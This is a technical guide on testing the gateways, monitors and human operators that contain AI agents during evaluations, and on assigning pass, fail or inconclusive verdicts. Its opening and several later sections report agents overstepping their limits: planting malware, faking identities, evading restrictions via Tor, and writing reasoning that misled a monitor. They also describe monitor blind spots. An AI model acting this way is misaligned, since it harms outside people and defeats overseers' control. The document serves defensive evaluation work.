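In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to vouch for its proposed change. It also contacted real people and sent them files, some of them harmful. After someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent planned to post a supporting comment from a second account a few minutes after its own denial, so that the comment would look independent. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) summarises AISI's technical report, which gives a 34.5-hour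 timeline of the attack.

A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

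On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the out-of-scope activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Detection also depended on the agent using Tor, and an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. To find out whether anything similar had happened elsewhere, AISI had to review all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

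AISI gives several causes for the agents going out of scope. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. Agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfigured prompt doesn't explain every case. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet against others. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

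AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and missing classifiers. Without settling that disagreement, a team can test its monitor by staging the event it considers unlikely and seeing whether anyone notices.

AISI promised three changes: finer network controls in its cyber ranges, with internet access no longer the default; real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions; and evaluations designed on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, with checks that the intended solution works. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluation activity.

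AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published such a review. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the four incidents in Irregular's environments, not this one.

### Planting events

A planted event is a harmless imitation of what the monitor should report. Two older fields, antivirus software and airport security, use planted events routinely. Antivirus companies agreed on the EICAR test file, a short, harmless program that their scanners report as if it were a virus. An administrator copies it to a computer and checks that the scanner reacts and that the warning reaches the right screen. At airports, threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to flag it, and the software then reveals that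 the threat was fictitious and records whether the screener caught it.

Detecting the EICAR file shows that the scanner is running and connected. It is little evidence that the scanner would catch a new virus, because antivirus makers programmed their scanners to recognise this particular file. Threat image projection tests the person at the screen during ordinary work. A test of an evaluation's monitor needs to cover both the software and the person using it.

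In the running example, the testers send the planted events from a fresh virtual machine with no agent in it. The gateway stays closed, because the monitor's objective requires an alert even when the gateway blocks the attempt. Each type of event has a benign look-alike as its negative control.

| Planted event | Benign look-alike |
|---|---|
| A web request to the testers' own server, by numerical address | An API call whose text contains that address |
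| The same request over IPv6 | An API call over IPv6, if the provider accepts one |
| A lookup of a name in the testers' own domain | A lookup of the API's name |
| One small request every ten minutes for three hours | An API call on the same schedule |
| Data hidden in a ping, the short message that checks whether a computer is reachable | A ping from the virtual machine to itself |

The two members of each pair are similar in form, but only one sends anything to a forbidden destination. If the monitor alerts on both, it is reacting to the form. The only negative control in the monitor's current declaration is ten minutes of ordinary API calls, which would not reveal this problem, so the team should issue a new version of the declaration that includes the look-alikes.

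An evaluation with internet access needs other types of test events, such as opening an account, messaging a stranger or proposing a change to someone's code. The testers can stage these against accounts and code repositories they own.

For every event, the team records when it left the machine, when the monitor raised the alert, when the alert reached the operator, and when the operator ended the run. An event that never left the machine does not count as a miss. The operator should end a real but empty job, because an alert prevents nothing if the stop button is broken.

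Srivastava expresses the chance that the whole chain works as the product *dtc*, where *d* is the chance that the monitor detects a failure, *t* is the chance that someone then intervenes in time, and *c* is the chance that a timely intervention contains the failure. If these are 95%, 80% and 90%, the chain works 68% of the time, and a team that reports only the 95% detection rate overstates its protection.

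### How many events are enough

A monitor that reports ten out of ten planted events may still have a true detection rate well below 100%. A monitor with a rate of 74% would catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten out of ten therefore supports a rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* out of *n* supports a rate of at least 0.05^(1/*n*) with the same confidence.

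| Planted events, all detected | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence | Chance of a breach after silence, at that rate and a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 74% | 2.8% |
| 20 | at least 86% | 1.5% |
| 59 | at least 95% | 0.55% |
| 299 | at least 99% | 0.11% |

Srivastava gives a lower limit of 69% for ten successful drills out of ten because he uses a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error on each side. Either a one-sided or a two-sided interval is acceptable if the team chooses it before the test.

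To show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of events, the team needs 59 test events if the monitor misses none, or 93 if it misses one. The team must set the number before testing, because adding events until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

The 20 planted attempts in the monitor's declaration support a detection rate of 86% for the mixture as a whole. Split evenly among the five types in the table, that is four attempts per type, and four detections out of four support a rate of only 47%. If the agent mostly uses name lookups, the 47% figure is the relevant one. Supporting 95% for every type takes 5 × 59 = 295 events. A script can send that many, but a person who receives 295 test alerts in a day will soon stop treating them as real. The team can check all 295 as far as the alert log and follow a smaller random sample through to the operator.

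The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. A fixed rule that catches one packet will catch 59 identical copies of it, so the copies add almost no information. The testers should vary the address, port, size, timing and program between events.

### Whether planted events resemble real ones

Even a test with 59 varied events measures only how well the monitor detects planted events. The result applies to a real agent if the real events are about as easy to detect as the planted ones. Replaying recordings of real incidents is one way to check this.

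Anthropic replayed its incidents through several monitors. The after-the-fact monitor that Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A team that tested this monitor by planting actions without reasoning could have measured a rate of around 50%, then relied on the monitor in a setting where the reasoning was included and it flagged only about 1%.

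Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input does not work in every case. In the internal research model's incident, the same monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions alone raised no flag. Planted events for a monitor that reads reasoning should therefore include some with a plausible excuse, some with an open admission and some with no explanation. A monitor that reads only network traffic, like the one in the running example, does not receive the model's excuse.

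Detection also varied widely between incidents. Anthropic's coding product has a classifier that denies dangerous actions. In the replays, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's transcript looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. An average over the three incidents would hide how few of the research model's actions the classifier would have denied.

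OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. Both companies built these monitors after learning what had gone wrong, so the replays test them on cases their designers already knew about. A fairer test would use an incident the designers had not seen.

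Teams without an incident of their own can ask someone who doesn't know the alert rules to design some of the planted events. They can also mix the planted records with records of real agent activity and ask a colleague to identify the planted ones. If the colleague can easily do so from a clue such as an odd file name or an unusually tidy command, the monitor may be relying on the same clue. Planted events should also occur late in a long run, since Irregular's incidents usually began after hundreds of turns.

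Monitors, at least those that read reasoning, should be tested again on each new model, because a detection rate measured on one model's transcripts may not hold for its successor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications of the AISI incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers and warns that such justifications could make monitoring harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening.

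### Rare events among permitted attacks

Irregular's monitoring problem is harder than the one in the running example. The monitor has to find rare forbidden attacks among many permitted ones, and Irregular says existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag the majority of the permitted attacks too. The company also typically has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs.

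By Bayes' rule, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts false when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 runs in a million contain a forbidden attack (Irregular puts its own rate below this), and a monitor catches 95% of them but also raises an alert in 1% of clean runs. It produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of AISI's runs, and at that rate 96% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 clean runs for true alerts to equal false ones.

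Irregular sensibly concludes that a monitor has to take the design of each evaluation into account. The simplest way to do this is to give the monitor the list of permitted targets, so that it checks where an attack is going before it checks whether the activity looks hostile. The benign look-alikes used to test such a monitor should then be real attacks on permitted machines. Using web requests and API calls instead would make its false-alarm rate look much lower than it is.

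Before the incidents, Anthropic usually read a sample of transcripts after the runs, which works badly for detecting rare events. Six of the runs in Anthropic's first review contained attacks. A random 1% sample of all the runs in that review would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its samples. Reading transcripts afterwards would also have detected an attack only after it had happened.

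Anthropic therefore moved to its blocking classifier, which acts during the run. It had already monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but the new classifier covers its internal cyber evaluations generally. It also built a similar classifier for training, modified so that the model would not learn to evade it. Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end any run that leaves its scope.

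Blocking an action before it happens matters when harm follows quickly. In a September incident at OpenAI, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured name-lookup system. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was very fast by AISI's standard in July. But the malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems in less than an hour, so a reviewer who started after 18 minutes might have been too late to protect some of them.

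Random sampling can still help estimate what a monitor misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of lightweight classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends later reviewers a random 5% of the activity that this layer passes as harmless. Each real event they find represents about 20 that the layer missed, so the detection rate can be estimated from real events instead of planted ones. The estimate is poor when events are rare. If the layer missed 20 events, there is about a 36% chance that a 5% sample would contain none of them. The estimate also covers only events that the later reviewers recognise. OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the first layer and go straight to the second.

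### Testing the person who receives the alert

People can receive an alert and still not act on it. After the alert in June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed true warnings about training environments were under pressure that is common in handling alerts. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that was flagged. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

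Srivastava proposes that, in such cases, an organisation may credit human involvement as a control only after measuring it with seeded errors (mistakes inserted on purpose) at a realistic workload. The measurement covers how many errors the reviewers catch, how often they intervene wrongly, how readily they defer to the machine and how quickly they escalate a problem. Under this rule, the claim of oversight is refuted if the reviewers cannot block or reverse the action, however attentive they are. For high-consequence claims, a team's measurement of its own reviewers doesn't count.

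Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions, and Srivastava concedes that seeded-error tests are costly and that people can game them. The rule is still reasonable, because it requires no more of a human reviewer than the team already requires of the gateway.

In the running example, a colleague outside the monitoring team plants alerts in the operator's normal queue over several weeks. The operator knows that this happens but not when. Some of the alerts should describe forbidden traffic, and others should describe permitted traffic that looks odd, because otherwise an operator who ends every run would get a perfect score. The workload also has to be realistic, because an operator who receives one alert on a quiet morning will probably do better than one who receives the fortieth at the end of a night shift.

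If some alerts are planted, an operator may dismiss a real one as another test. The operator should therefore complete the full response to every alert, and the colleague who holds the list of planted alerts should reveal a plant only afterwards. In a live evaluation, this will sometimes end a run unnecessarily. Teams can limit these interruptions by planting most alerts during rehearsals and only a few during real runs.

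The sample sizes also apply to human operators. An operator who handles ten out of ten planted alerts correctly has shown a success rate of at least 74% for that operator and that workload. Splitting the ten alerts among ten operators gives some evidence about the group, but hardly any about each operator.

### Silencing a sensor

The last test checks whether anyone notices when the monitor stops working. While an empty job runs, a supervisor cuts off the monitor's traffic. An alarm should reach the operator within a preset time limit, and the operator should follow the plan for a monitor that receives no traffic. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices from NIST and its partner agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

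The easiest version of the test is to stop the monitor's program, which the missed heartbeat should reveal. The supervisor should also test failures that leave the program running. For example, the monitor can lose its network feed while its heartbeats continue. The alarm then has to come from a check for missing traffic, such as a rule that triggers when the gateway logs API calls but the monitor has received none. The monitor can also detect an event and log the alert while the service that pages the operator is down. In that case, an alarm has to reach the operator by a different route.

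After reconnecting the sensor, the supervisor sends another planted event to confirm that alerts are arriving again. Some monitors never read the traffic they missed while they were down. If such a monitor goes down during a real evaluation, the team has to examine the separate recording of the traffic from that period, because the monitor could not have detected anything in it.

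## Deciding between pass, fail and inconclusive

After the probes and planted events, the team has to use its records to reach a verdict on each control. A glossary in *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines a test outcome as the sequence of events that occurred and a test verdict as a statement of pass, fail or inconclusive. Two assessors can agree about every packet in the outcome and still give different verdicts if nobody has settled what each verdict requires.

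### What each verdict requires

A control passes if the test was valid, the evidence is complete and the control met its objective. It fails if the evidence establishes at least one violation of the objective. Any other result is inconclusive.

A test is valid if it ran against the right system, every planned attempt took place, and the positive and negative controls gave the expected results. Evidence is complete if it includes every record that the pass depends on.

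Zhu and Chang's definition of sufficient evidence suggests a way to apply these requirements. The assessor considers every run that could have left exactly the records collected. If the control violated its objective in all of them, the verdict is fail. If the test was valid and the control met its objective in all of them, the verdict is pass. If the possible runs differ, as they do when the recorder may have been switched off, the verdict is inconclusive.

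A fail needs less evidence than a pass because the objective covers every program and every destination. One escaped packet shows that the objective was not met, but blocked probes only support a pass for the routes the testers tried. Because the objective is that no program "can" send data elsewhere, testers cannot give a pass for a day on which no program tried to, even if the records are perfect.

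One way to produce a false fail is to count a blocked attempt as a violation. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026), a paper on assessing agents that change stored data, describes an agent that had to close a support ticket for a user called alice. Its first request gave the wrong name, and the simulated system refused it and changed nothing. The second request gave the right name, and the run passed. Similarly, the gateway should not get a fail verdict just because something tried to get past it.

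The other mistake is to overlook an innocent explanation. The third linked probe, for example, is supposed to get out because the supervisor has lifted the block. Before giving a fail, the assessor has to confirm that the block was in place and that the packet came from the virtual machine during the period in scope.

The assessor can then decide in this order:

1. Check that the records belong to this control, this version of it and this test. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, whatever they show.
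2. Look for a violation. If the records establish one, the control fails.
3. Check the positive and negative controls, the list of attempts and any gaps in the records. If the test was invalid or necessary evidence is missing, the result is inconclusive.
4. Compare the results with the pass criteria in the declaration. If the control meets them all, it passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

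### Causes of an inconclusive result

An inconclusive verdict is much more useful if it comes with a cause, since a lost log and an ambiguous objective need different repairs.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The attempt never took place | A script reports that it sent a probe, but the recorder in front of the gateway captured nothing. |
| A positive or negative control failed | The permitted API call got no answer, so the machine may have had no network. |
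| Records are missing | The gateway's log skips three numbers at the moment of a probe. |
| The testers tested the wrong version | They sent the probes through a spare gateway with different rules. |
| The environment had a fault | The test server was down, so the probe would have failed without the block. |
| The criteria don't cover the result | An alert reached a colleague standing in for the operator, and the declaration doesn't say whether that counts. |

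Testing the wrong version is easy to miss because the records may show no faults. Gao edited 48 copies of evidence from agent runs, for instance by changing the recorded specification or the identity of the measuring software. A check that only confirmed that the files were intact accepted 36 of them. A check that also compared the files with the declared task and test set-up accepted none. A gateway's test record should therefore include the gateway's software version and a fingerprint of its rules, and the assessor should compare both with the gateway that the evaluation will use.

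Undefined criteria may cause inconclusive results more often than it seems. Zhu and Chang label each inconclusive result by whether it lacked a criterion or evidence. In their main set of results, 12 of the 14 inconclusive ones lacked a criterion, so collecting more records cannot settle them.

An attempt that never took place can also be interpreted in more than one way. In EnvOS, the change that the agent is meant to face occurs only if the agent first opens certain pages. Kadu and colleagues decided in advance to count runs without the change as failures in a task on insurance claims but to replace them in the clinic task. Either rule can be reasonable, but a team that chose between them after seeing the results could pick the one that made those results look better. For the gateway, replacement is clearly the better rule, because the testers send the probes themselves and a probe that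 was never sent provides no evidence about the gateway.

### Not applicable, not run and error

Three other labels describe the state of a test and should be kept separate from its verdict. "Not applicable" means that the objective does not concern this system. "Not run" means that nobody ran the test. "Error" means that the test equipment or software broke down.

Conformance testers have for decades distinguished inconclusive tests from those that are inapplicable or defective. *Conformance Testing* (1993), a set of guidelines for filling in test reports, tells the laboratory to deselect a test if the product lacks the feature or the test does not apply. If the test itself is defective, the laboratory reports it as selected but not run and includes the error. A test is inconclusive if it ran without a known defect but did not achieve its purpose, and the guidelines call for someone to analyse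 it by hand.

The simplest arrangement is to give each test separate fields for its state and its verdict. A test that is not applicable or not run has no verdict. A test that ended in an error still gets a verdict, which is fail if the records already establish a violation and inconclusive if they don't. If a single field held both, a test in which a leak occurred could be entered as "error" instead of "fail".

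"Not applicable" needs the most scrutiny because it removes a test from the list without anyone running it. The team should record the fact that makes the test irrelevant and the evidence for that fact. "Not run" at least shows that a test is missing, but it is no more reassuring than an inconclusive result, because if the monitor's test is not run, nobody knows whether the monitor works.

### ISO/IEC 9646 and TTCN-3

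The three verdicts come from ISO/IEC 9646, a standard for testing whether communication software follows its specification. ITU-T (1995), the United Nations body for telecommunications standards, published the same framework as Recommendation X.290. In this framework, a test passes if there is evidence that the product meets the requirement being tested and the testers have detected no invalid event of any kind. It fails if there is proof that the product breaks that requirement or if the testers have detected at least one invalid event. It is inconclusive if the assessor can give neither verdict.

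The second condition for a pass is valuable because it catches faults outside the test's purpose. Suppose a test focuses on IPv6 requests and the gateway blocks them all, but an unrelated name lookup gets out during the test. The lookup is an invalid event, so the test fails. ISO/IEC (1995) allows a test suite to define classes of fail, one for severe non-conformance and another for invalid behaviour that still satisfied the test's purpose. A team could use these classes to decide what to repair first, but a gateway with either class of fail is unfit for use.

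Under ISO/IEC 9646, the written test should also be complete enough that an assessor can assign a clear verdict to every possible outcome. The "any other outcome" rows in the control declarations serve this purpose. The scheme defines inconclusive only as neither pass nor fail, which is a weakness because the verdict alone doesn't show the cause.

TTCN-3, a programming language for writing such tests, adds rules for combining results while a test runs. ETSI's *ES 201 873-1* (2021), the language's core specification, defines five verdicts: none, pass, inconclusive, fail and error. A test may consist of several components running at once, each with its own verdict, which starts at "none". As each component finishes, its verdict updates the verdict of the whole test. For both the components and the whole test, a new verdict replaces the old one only if it is worse, in the order none, pass, inconclusive,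 fail. If one component reports that a forbidden packet got out and another then reports a successful API call, the test still fails. A test in which no component sets a verdict ends as "none", so it cannot pass by default.

Unlike the other verdicts, "error" cannot be set by the programmer. The test system assigns it when something goes wrong in the test itself, such as when the test exceeds its time limit and the system stops it. No other verdict can override an error. This rule protects against a false pass from a broken test, but it can also hide a true fail. Suppose a component records an escaped packet and the test then freezes until the time limit. TTCN-3 returns "error", and a reader who sees only that word may assume that the test found nothing.

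The specification also lets the programmer attach a reason to each verdict, but a later verdict that overwrites the first without giving a reason erases the earlier reason. A team should keep every reason, because an inconclusive result caused by a lost log may still need attention after another probe has changed the verdict to a fail.

### XCCDF and NIST SP 800-53A

XCCDF (the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format), NIST's format for automated checks of a computer's security settings, has nine result codes. "Pass" and "fail" have their usual meanings, and "fixed" marks a rule that failed before someone repaired the setting. "Error" means the checking software could not finish, perhaps because it lacked permissions, and "unknown" means it could not determine the result. "Not applicable", "not checked" and "not selected" distinguish three reasons for having no result, and "informational"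 marks output that is not a judgment.

This detail helps whoever has to repair the checks, but a manager has to know which of the nine codes leave a risk open. "Not checked" sounds harmless in a long report, even though it may apply to the one setting that matters.

NIST SP 800-53A allows only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses the same pair. "Satisfied" means that the control met the assessment objective with a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" means that the assessor found potential anomalies that the organisation may need to address, or could not get enough information to decide.

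Under this scheme, a missing record never counts in a control's favour, so nobody gains by withholding one. But a broken gateway and a lost log receive the same finding, even though a broken gateway calls for urgent repair and a review of earlier runs, while a lost log may only call for a new disk. An assessor can explain the difference in the report, but a summary that only counts findings won't show it.

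| Scheme | Possible results | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 9646 | Pass, fail, inconclusive | Covers every outcome with three verdicts | The cause of an inconclusive result |
| TTCN-3 | None, pass, inconclusive, fail, error | A later success cannot hide an earlier failure | An error can hide a failure |
| XCCDF | Nine codes | Separates many reasons for having no clear result | Simplicity, since readers must know which codes leave a risk open |
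| NIST SP 800-53A | Satisfied, other than satisfied | Missing information never helps a control | The difference between a broken control and missing evidence |

The three verdicts of ISO/IEC 9646 work best for evaluation controls if the team also records a cause and, in a separate field, the state of the test. The team can then apply the caution of NIST's scheme by allowing the evaluation to start only after a pass.

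### AgentEval's three-valued rule

Gao gives the most precise version of the rule. AgentEval judges an agent against a contract, which is a written list of obligations. If an agent handles refunds, for example, the contract might require that the money moves exactly once and that no other order changes. Let Γ be the contract, J its set of obligations and ξ everything that happened in the run. If g_j(ξ) is true when the agent met obligation *j*, the agent truly satisfied the contract when

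Y*_Γ(ξ) = ⋀_{j∈J} g_j(ξ)

is true, which means that it met every obligation. The assessor does not have ξ, only the retained evidence *e*. The assessment based on that evidence is

Ŷ_Γ(e) = +, if *e* establishes every required obligation;

Ŷ_Γ(e) = −, if *e* establishes a violation of a required obligation;

Ŷ_Γ(e) = ?, if *e* establishes neither.

A pass requires evidence that every obligation was met, while a fail requires evidence that just one was violated. An established violation is therefore still a fail, not inconclusive, when an unrelated fact is missing. This rule applies only if the contract defines every obligation and the evidence belongs to the right run and contract.

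AgentEval's software stores five statuses: PASS, FAIL, PARTIAL, UNKNOWN and INVALID. In one study, Gao counted PASS as +, FAIL and PARTIAL as −, and UNKNOWN and INVALID as ?. He treats a mismatch between the evidence and the contract as invalid, and an interrupted run as a failure of measurement. PARTIAL is not useful in a gateway's declaration, because if the gateway blocks nine routes out of ten, an agent can still leave by the tenth.

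The same study shows why missing evidence should not count as a violation. It covered 192 runs in which agents processed returns for a simulated shop. Two separately written programs agreed that the agents had completed the return correctly in 187 runs and incorrectly in five. Gao then made copies of the records and removed the fields the checker needed. The basic checker returned FAIL for all 192 copies, which was wrong for the 187 correct runs. A version that first looked for missing fields returned UNKNOWN for all 192.

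The stored records of those tests are correctly labelled UNKNOWN, but they also have a score of zero. The zero is only a placeholder, and Gao did not average it, but anyone who averaged the scores without checking the status would count missing evidence as failures. It is safer to leave the score blank.

AgentEval does not apply its rule consistently. An older component for combining checks can return UNKNOWN when one check is unresolved, even if another has failed. Gao documents this behaviour and keeps it separate from the newer rule. A team that adopts similar software should test it with one failed check and one unresolved check to confirm that the combined result is fail.

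### A forbidden packet and a missing log

Suppose the testers send a forbidden request with the block in place, and their server outside the gateway receives it. The outer recorder also captures the request, but the gateway's log was down for two minutes and has no entry for it.

The gateway fails under AgentEval's rule because two records show that the packet got out. Nothing in the gateway's missing log could change that, but without the log it is harder to find out why it happened.

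EnvOS, by Kadu and colleagues, uses a different order, first deciding whether a run is valid under rules fixed in advance and only then whether the agent succeeded. A team that applied this order to the gateway, with a working log as one condition for a valid run, would set the result aside and repeat the test. But an overload might have caused both the leak and the loss of the log. The repeat would then run on a lightly loaded gateway and could well pass, so the team would have discarded the only test that revealed the fault.

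The order makes sense in EnvOS because, if a message never reached the agent, the failure may not have been the agent's. The missing gateway log, however, doesn't change whether the packet got out.

EnvOS also compares success rates, where the AgentEval rule could introduce a bias. For example, suppose the team measures the monitor's detection rate by planting 100 events. The monitor raises an alert for 80 of them, and the separate traffic recording is missing for half of the 100. An alert proves that the event left the machine, so the team could count all 80 detections. Without an alert or a recording, the team cannot tell whether the event left, so it would have to drop about ten of the 20 misses. The apparent detection rate would then be 80 out of 90, or 89%, although the true rate is 80%. If the team instead drops every event without a recording, detected or not, about 40 of the remaining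 50 events are detections, and the rate is still 80%. This works as long as the recording is no more likely to be missing when the monitor fails.

Each rule is therefore right for a different kind of claim. If a single event can violate an objective, the assessor should let an established violation stand as long as the facts it depends on are valid. For a rate, the team should decide which events count without looking at their results. If one of the excluded events was clearly a missed alert, the monitor still fails its declared objective, which requires an alert for every attempt.

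A missing record can leave it unclear whether a violation occurred. If the lost log was the only evidence of when the supervisor lifted the block, the packet might have been the third probe, which was meant to get out. The result is then inconclusive under either rule.

When a limit is reached, the verdict also depends on whether the limit applies to the system being tested or to the test itself. Kadu and colleagues count a valid run as a failure if the agent uses up its permitted number of actions, while TTCN-3 returns "error" if a test exceeds its time limit. In the running example, an alert that misses the 60-second limit is the monitor's failure, but a verdict script that freezes is an error in the test.

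### Six cases from the running example

In these cases, the testers have done everything in the declarations unless the case mentions a problem.

| What happened | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway refused every probe and let the API call through. The operator's alert log was down. | Gateway: pass. Monitor: inconclusive. | The gateway's objective does not depend on alerts. The monitor's objective does, and nobody can show that they arrived. |
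| The gateway refused every probe, but the outer recorder captured the machine's operating system contacting its maker's update server. | Fail | The objective covers every program in the machine. It makes no difference that the testers did not plan this connection or that it was harmless. |
| The test server received the third request on the list with the block in place. The script that works out the verdict crashed at the fifth. | Fail, with the state "error" | The crash cannot undo a violation that other records establish. |
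| The gateway refused every probe, but the testers had used a spare gateway with an older set of rules. | Inconclusive | The result describes the spare. The evaluation will use a gateway that nobody has tested. |
| The testers could not send the IPv6 probe because the machine had IPv6 switched off. | Inconclusive | The declaration assumes an agent with administrator rights, which could switch IPv6 on. |
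| The monitor raised 19 alerts within 60 seconds of the planted attempts. The last took 75 seconds. | Fail if the clocks agree to within a second, inconclusive if they may differ by 20 | In the second case, the true delay could be anywhere from 55 to 95 seconds. |

The IPv6 case is the most likely to be marked "not applicable". That label would be justified if the team had evidence that the network outside the virtual machine could not carry IPv6 at all. But as things stand, the testers can switch IPv6 on and send the probe.

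The late alert is more likely to cause an argument, but the monitor failed the test because it took 75 seconds and the current version of the declaration allows 60. An engineer may point out that 75 is close to 60 and that the operator could still have stopped the run. If the limit was too strict, the team can change it in a new version. Calling the result inconclusive would wrongly suggest that the evidence is in doubt.

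If the spare gateway had let a probe through, the spare would have failed and the verdict on the real gateway would have stayed inconclusive, but the team would have had a strong reason to try that probe first when testing the real gateway.

### Whether a third verdict lets assessors avoid decisions

A sceptical manager may reasonably object that "inconclusive" is a polite name for failure. A fail means repairs, a search through earlier runs and perhaps an apology to a customer. An assessor who wants to avoid this can describe a leak as an odd result that needs more study. The late alert is a case where that would be very tempting.

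Without the third verdict, however, assessors would have to label uncertain cases as passes or fails. If they chose pass, the gateway would be cleared for use even when the recorder had crashed. If they chose fail, engineers would waste time looking for faults in working controls, as with the 187 returns that the basic checker would have rejected. Engineers might also start to ignore fail verdicts because some turn out to be false.

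An inconclusive result should stop the evaluation from starting, just as a fail does, so that the assessor can't use it to avoid a fail and keep the evaluation on schedule. The assessor should also name the missing fact and a test that could supply it. If the assessor cannot think of any fact that would change the verdict, the evidence probably already supports a pass or a fail.

Software can enforce part of this. libverify_core, a library that checks software development practices, defines four statuses in *control.rs*: satisfied, violated, indeterminate and not applicable. The function that creates an indeterminate finding takes a reason and a list of gaps in the evidence. When evidence about a code repository's security settings is missing, the library returns "indeterminate" with those gaps. But when that evidence is only partial, the library passes it on just as it would complete evidence.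 Each check must then detect the gaps itself, or partial evidence could produce a "satisfied" finding.

Teams can also report inconclusive results in a way that makes them costly. If *n*₊ tests passed, *n*₋ failed and *n*_? were inconclusive, out of *N* in total, Gao's formula puts the share that would have passed with full evidence between

*n*₊ / *N* and (*n*₊ + *n*_?) / *N*.

The range of possible success rates contains the true rate if every test had a definite answer and the verdicts already given are correct. In one trial, Gao hid evidence from 96 of the 192 returns. The remaining records established 92 successes, so the range ran from 47.9%, if all the undecided returns were failures, to 97.9%, if all were successes. The rate with all the evidence, 97.4%, lay inside it, but a range that wide is a weak result. A team that reported only the decided cases would have claimed 92 out of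 96, or 96%, without telling readers that evidence was missing from half the returns.

An assessor can still manipulate the verdict by letting a log fail at a convenient moment, so the person who decides it should not be someone whose evaluation is waiting to start. A second assessor can also reach a verdict from the same records without seeing the first. If one assessor decides "fail" and the other "inconclusive", they can look for the fact they disagree on, and the team may find that the declaration did not settle it.

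## Handling inconclusive results and expired passes

After an inconclusive verdict, the team doesn't know whether the control works, and the evaluation is often due to start that day. Rerunning the test is often right, but a team that decides case by case when to rerun a test can get a pass for almost any control.

### After an inconclusive result

The team first holds the run if the control is critical, meaning that its failure alone could let the agent harm someone outside the environment or make the evaluation's result worthless. The gateway is critical, and so is the monitor if the evaluation has to report whether the agent tried to get out.

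Software should enforce any hold on an evaluation, because people under deadline pressure can talk themselves into ignoring a warning. GitHub Next's *Canary* is a small gate that screens untrusted text, such as a proposed change to a software package, before a more capable agent reads it. Three AI detectors each return "harmful" or "harmless", and the text goes through only if at least two return "harmless". Otherwise, for example when two answers are unreadable, the gate blocks the text, and the operator can quarantine it or send it to a person. The software that launches evaluations can work the same way. It should start a run only if it finds a current pass for every critical control, so that a missing verdict has the same effect as a fail.

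The team then records the cause and copies the logs before repairing anything, since restarting a crashed recorder may erase the evidence of why it crashed. Engineers repair the test and check the repair with a positive and a negative control. The team reruns the test only after that check, under a rule it wrote before the first attempt. If the engineers had to change the gateway itself, the old results no longer apply, and testing starts from the beginning. The team keeps the records of every attempt, including those it no longer relies on.

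### Rerunning until the control passes

Suppose that ten servers share the gateway's work and that three of them still have an old set of rules, which lets a forbidden request out. A test that reaches one of the ten at random fails 30% of the time. If the team repeats the test up to three times and stops at the first pass, its chance of getting a pass is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

If all three tests have to pass, the chance of missing this fault falls to 0.7³, or 34%. Getting it below 5% takes nine passes in a row.

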